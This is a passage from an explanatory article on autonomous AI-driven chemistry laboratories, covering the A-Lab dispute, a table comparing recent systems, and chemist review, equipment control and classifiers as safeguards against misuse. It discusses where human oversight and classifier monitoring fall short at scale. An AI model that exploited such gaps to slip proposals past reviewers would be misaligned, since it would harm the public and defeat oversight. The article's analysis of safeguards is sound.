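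A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made inorganic powders. People gave it a list of materials that calculations had predicted to be stable. Language models trained on the literature suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an algorithm revised the recipes that failed. The team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after running the lab continuously for 17 days. Сизов gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, which may reflect a later correction.

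Other chemists disputed the result. A-Lab's software had identified the products from X-ray patterns. A group including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalysed the patterns and argued in 2024 that the original analysis was unreliable and that the laboratory had made no new materials. They said many of the products were probably known compounds, with their atoms mixed more randomly than in the predicted materials. The A-Lab team defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that people could analyse the patterns better.

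| System | Goal | Design | Execution | Analysis | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Molecule.one, 2026 | People chose the reaction, GPT-5.4 the sulfonamides | GPT-5.4 and Maria AI, with corrections by chemists | Maria Lab, with help from people | Maria AI and GPT-5.4 | Chemists, by hand |
| Google and Molecule.one, 2026 | People asked for a one-pot reaction; the AI apparently chose nitrogen removal | Gemini 4 and Maria AI, with corrections by chemists | Maria Lab, plus some reactions by hand | Maria AI; chemists explained the failure | Chemists' exact part unclear |
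| Coscientist, 2023 | People | Coscientist | A robot, with people moving plates | Coscientist and the researchers | The researchers |
| A-Lab, 2023 | People, from computed predictions | Language models and an optimising algorithm | Robots | Software | Outside chemists, who disagreed |

The A-Lab dispute shows why the last column matters. Robots can make a product without anyone knowing for certain what it is, and a laboratory that makes hundreds of products will repeat a fault in its analysis hundreds of times. Molecule.one's chemists used NMR to check only four substrate pairs, but those checks protect the project from the main criticism of A-Lab. The checks were also among the least automated work done in the three months.

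### People as a safety control

OpenAI also relied on people to help prevent misuse. Knowledge used to make medicines can also be used to make poisons, so the company limited the project to a known reaction for drug-like molecules and excluded toxins and chemical weapons. GPT-5.4 had already undergone relevant evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and OpenAI designed the system to refuse harmful requests. The chemists provided an additional safeguard by choosing which proposals entered the laboratory, reviewing the experimental plans and keeping control of the equipment.

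These checks were practical at the project's scale. Chemists can read four proposals closely. They can also review the plan for the first campaign's 5,088 reactions, because the 20 starting molecules and 53 sets of conditions behind them fit on a few pages. A reviewer would also need to consider the 96 intended products, because two harmless ingredients can make a dangerous compound. People who control the equipment can also withhold a chemical or switch the robots off, which is a cruder safeguard but doesn't depend on anyone understanding the plan.

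Neither company has reported that a chemist rejected a proposal on safety grounds, so there is no evidence of how well the chemists' review would stop a dangerous one. OpenAI says the project did not test whether the system could help with harmful applications. The chemists were also reading the proposals mainly to find interesting experiments, which may make hazards easier to miss.

In the Gemini project, chemists checked and adjusted the 384 experiments but still missed an incompatibility that affected nearly all of them. Chemists would probably recognise a dangerous product more easily than a reaction that fails without obvious signs, because their training and legal duties make them look for hazards. Even so, their approval of a plan does not prove that they have foreseen what will happen in the wells.

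Review will also become harder if, as Jastrzębski expects, laboratories explore hundreds of ideas in parallel. The more cautious of XYZ's two experts points out that AI has not made human analysis faster, and warns against superficial checks by people who feel they must keep up. Chemists had plenty of time to read four proposals in three months, but with hundreds they would have to slow the laboratory down or read less carefully.

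Software can take over some of this work. Google DeepMind (2026) commissioned independent tests of whether Co-Scientist could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and used the findings to build classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals. A classifier can screen thousands of proposals, but it checks only the text, so it wouldn't detect a wrong bottle on the robot's deck. A laboratory could have a classifier sort the proposals and send only the doubtful ones to chemists, but people would then no longer see everything that reaches the robots.
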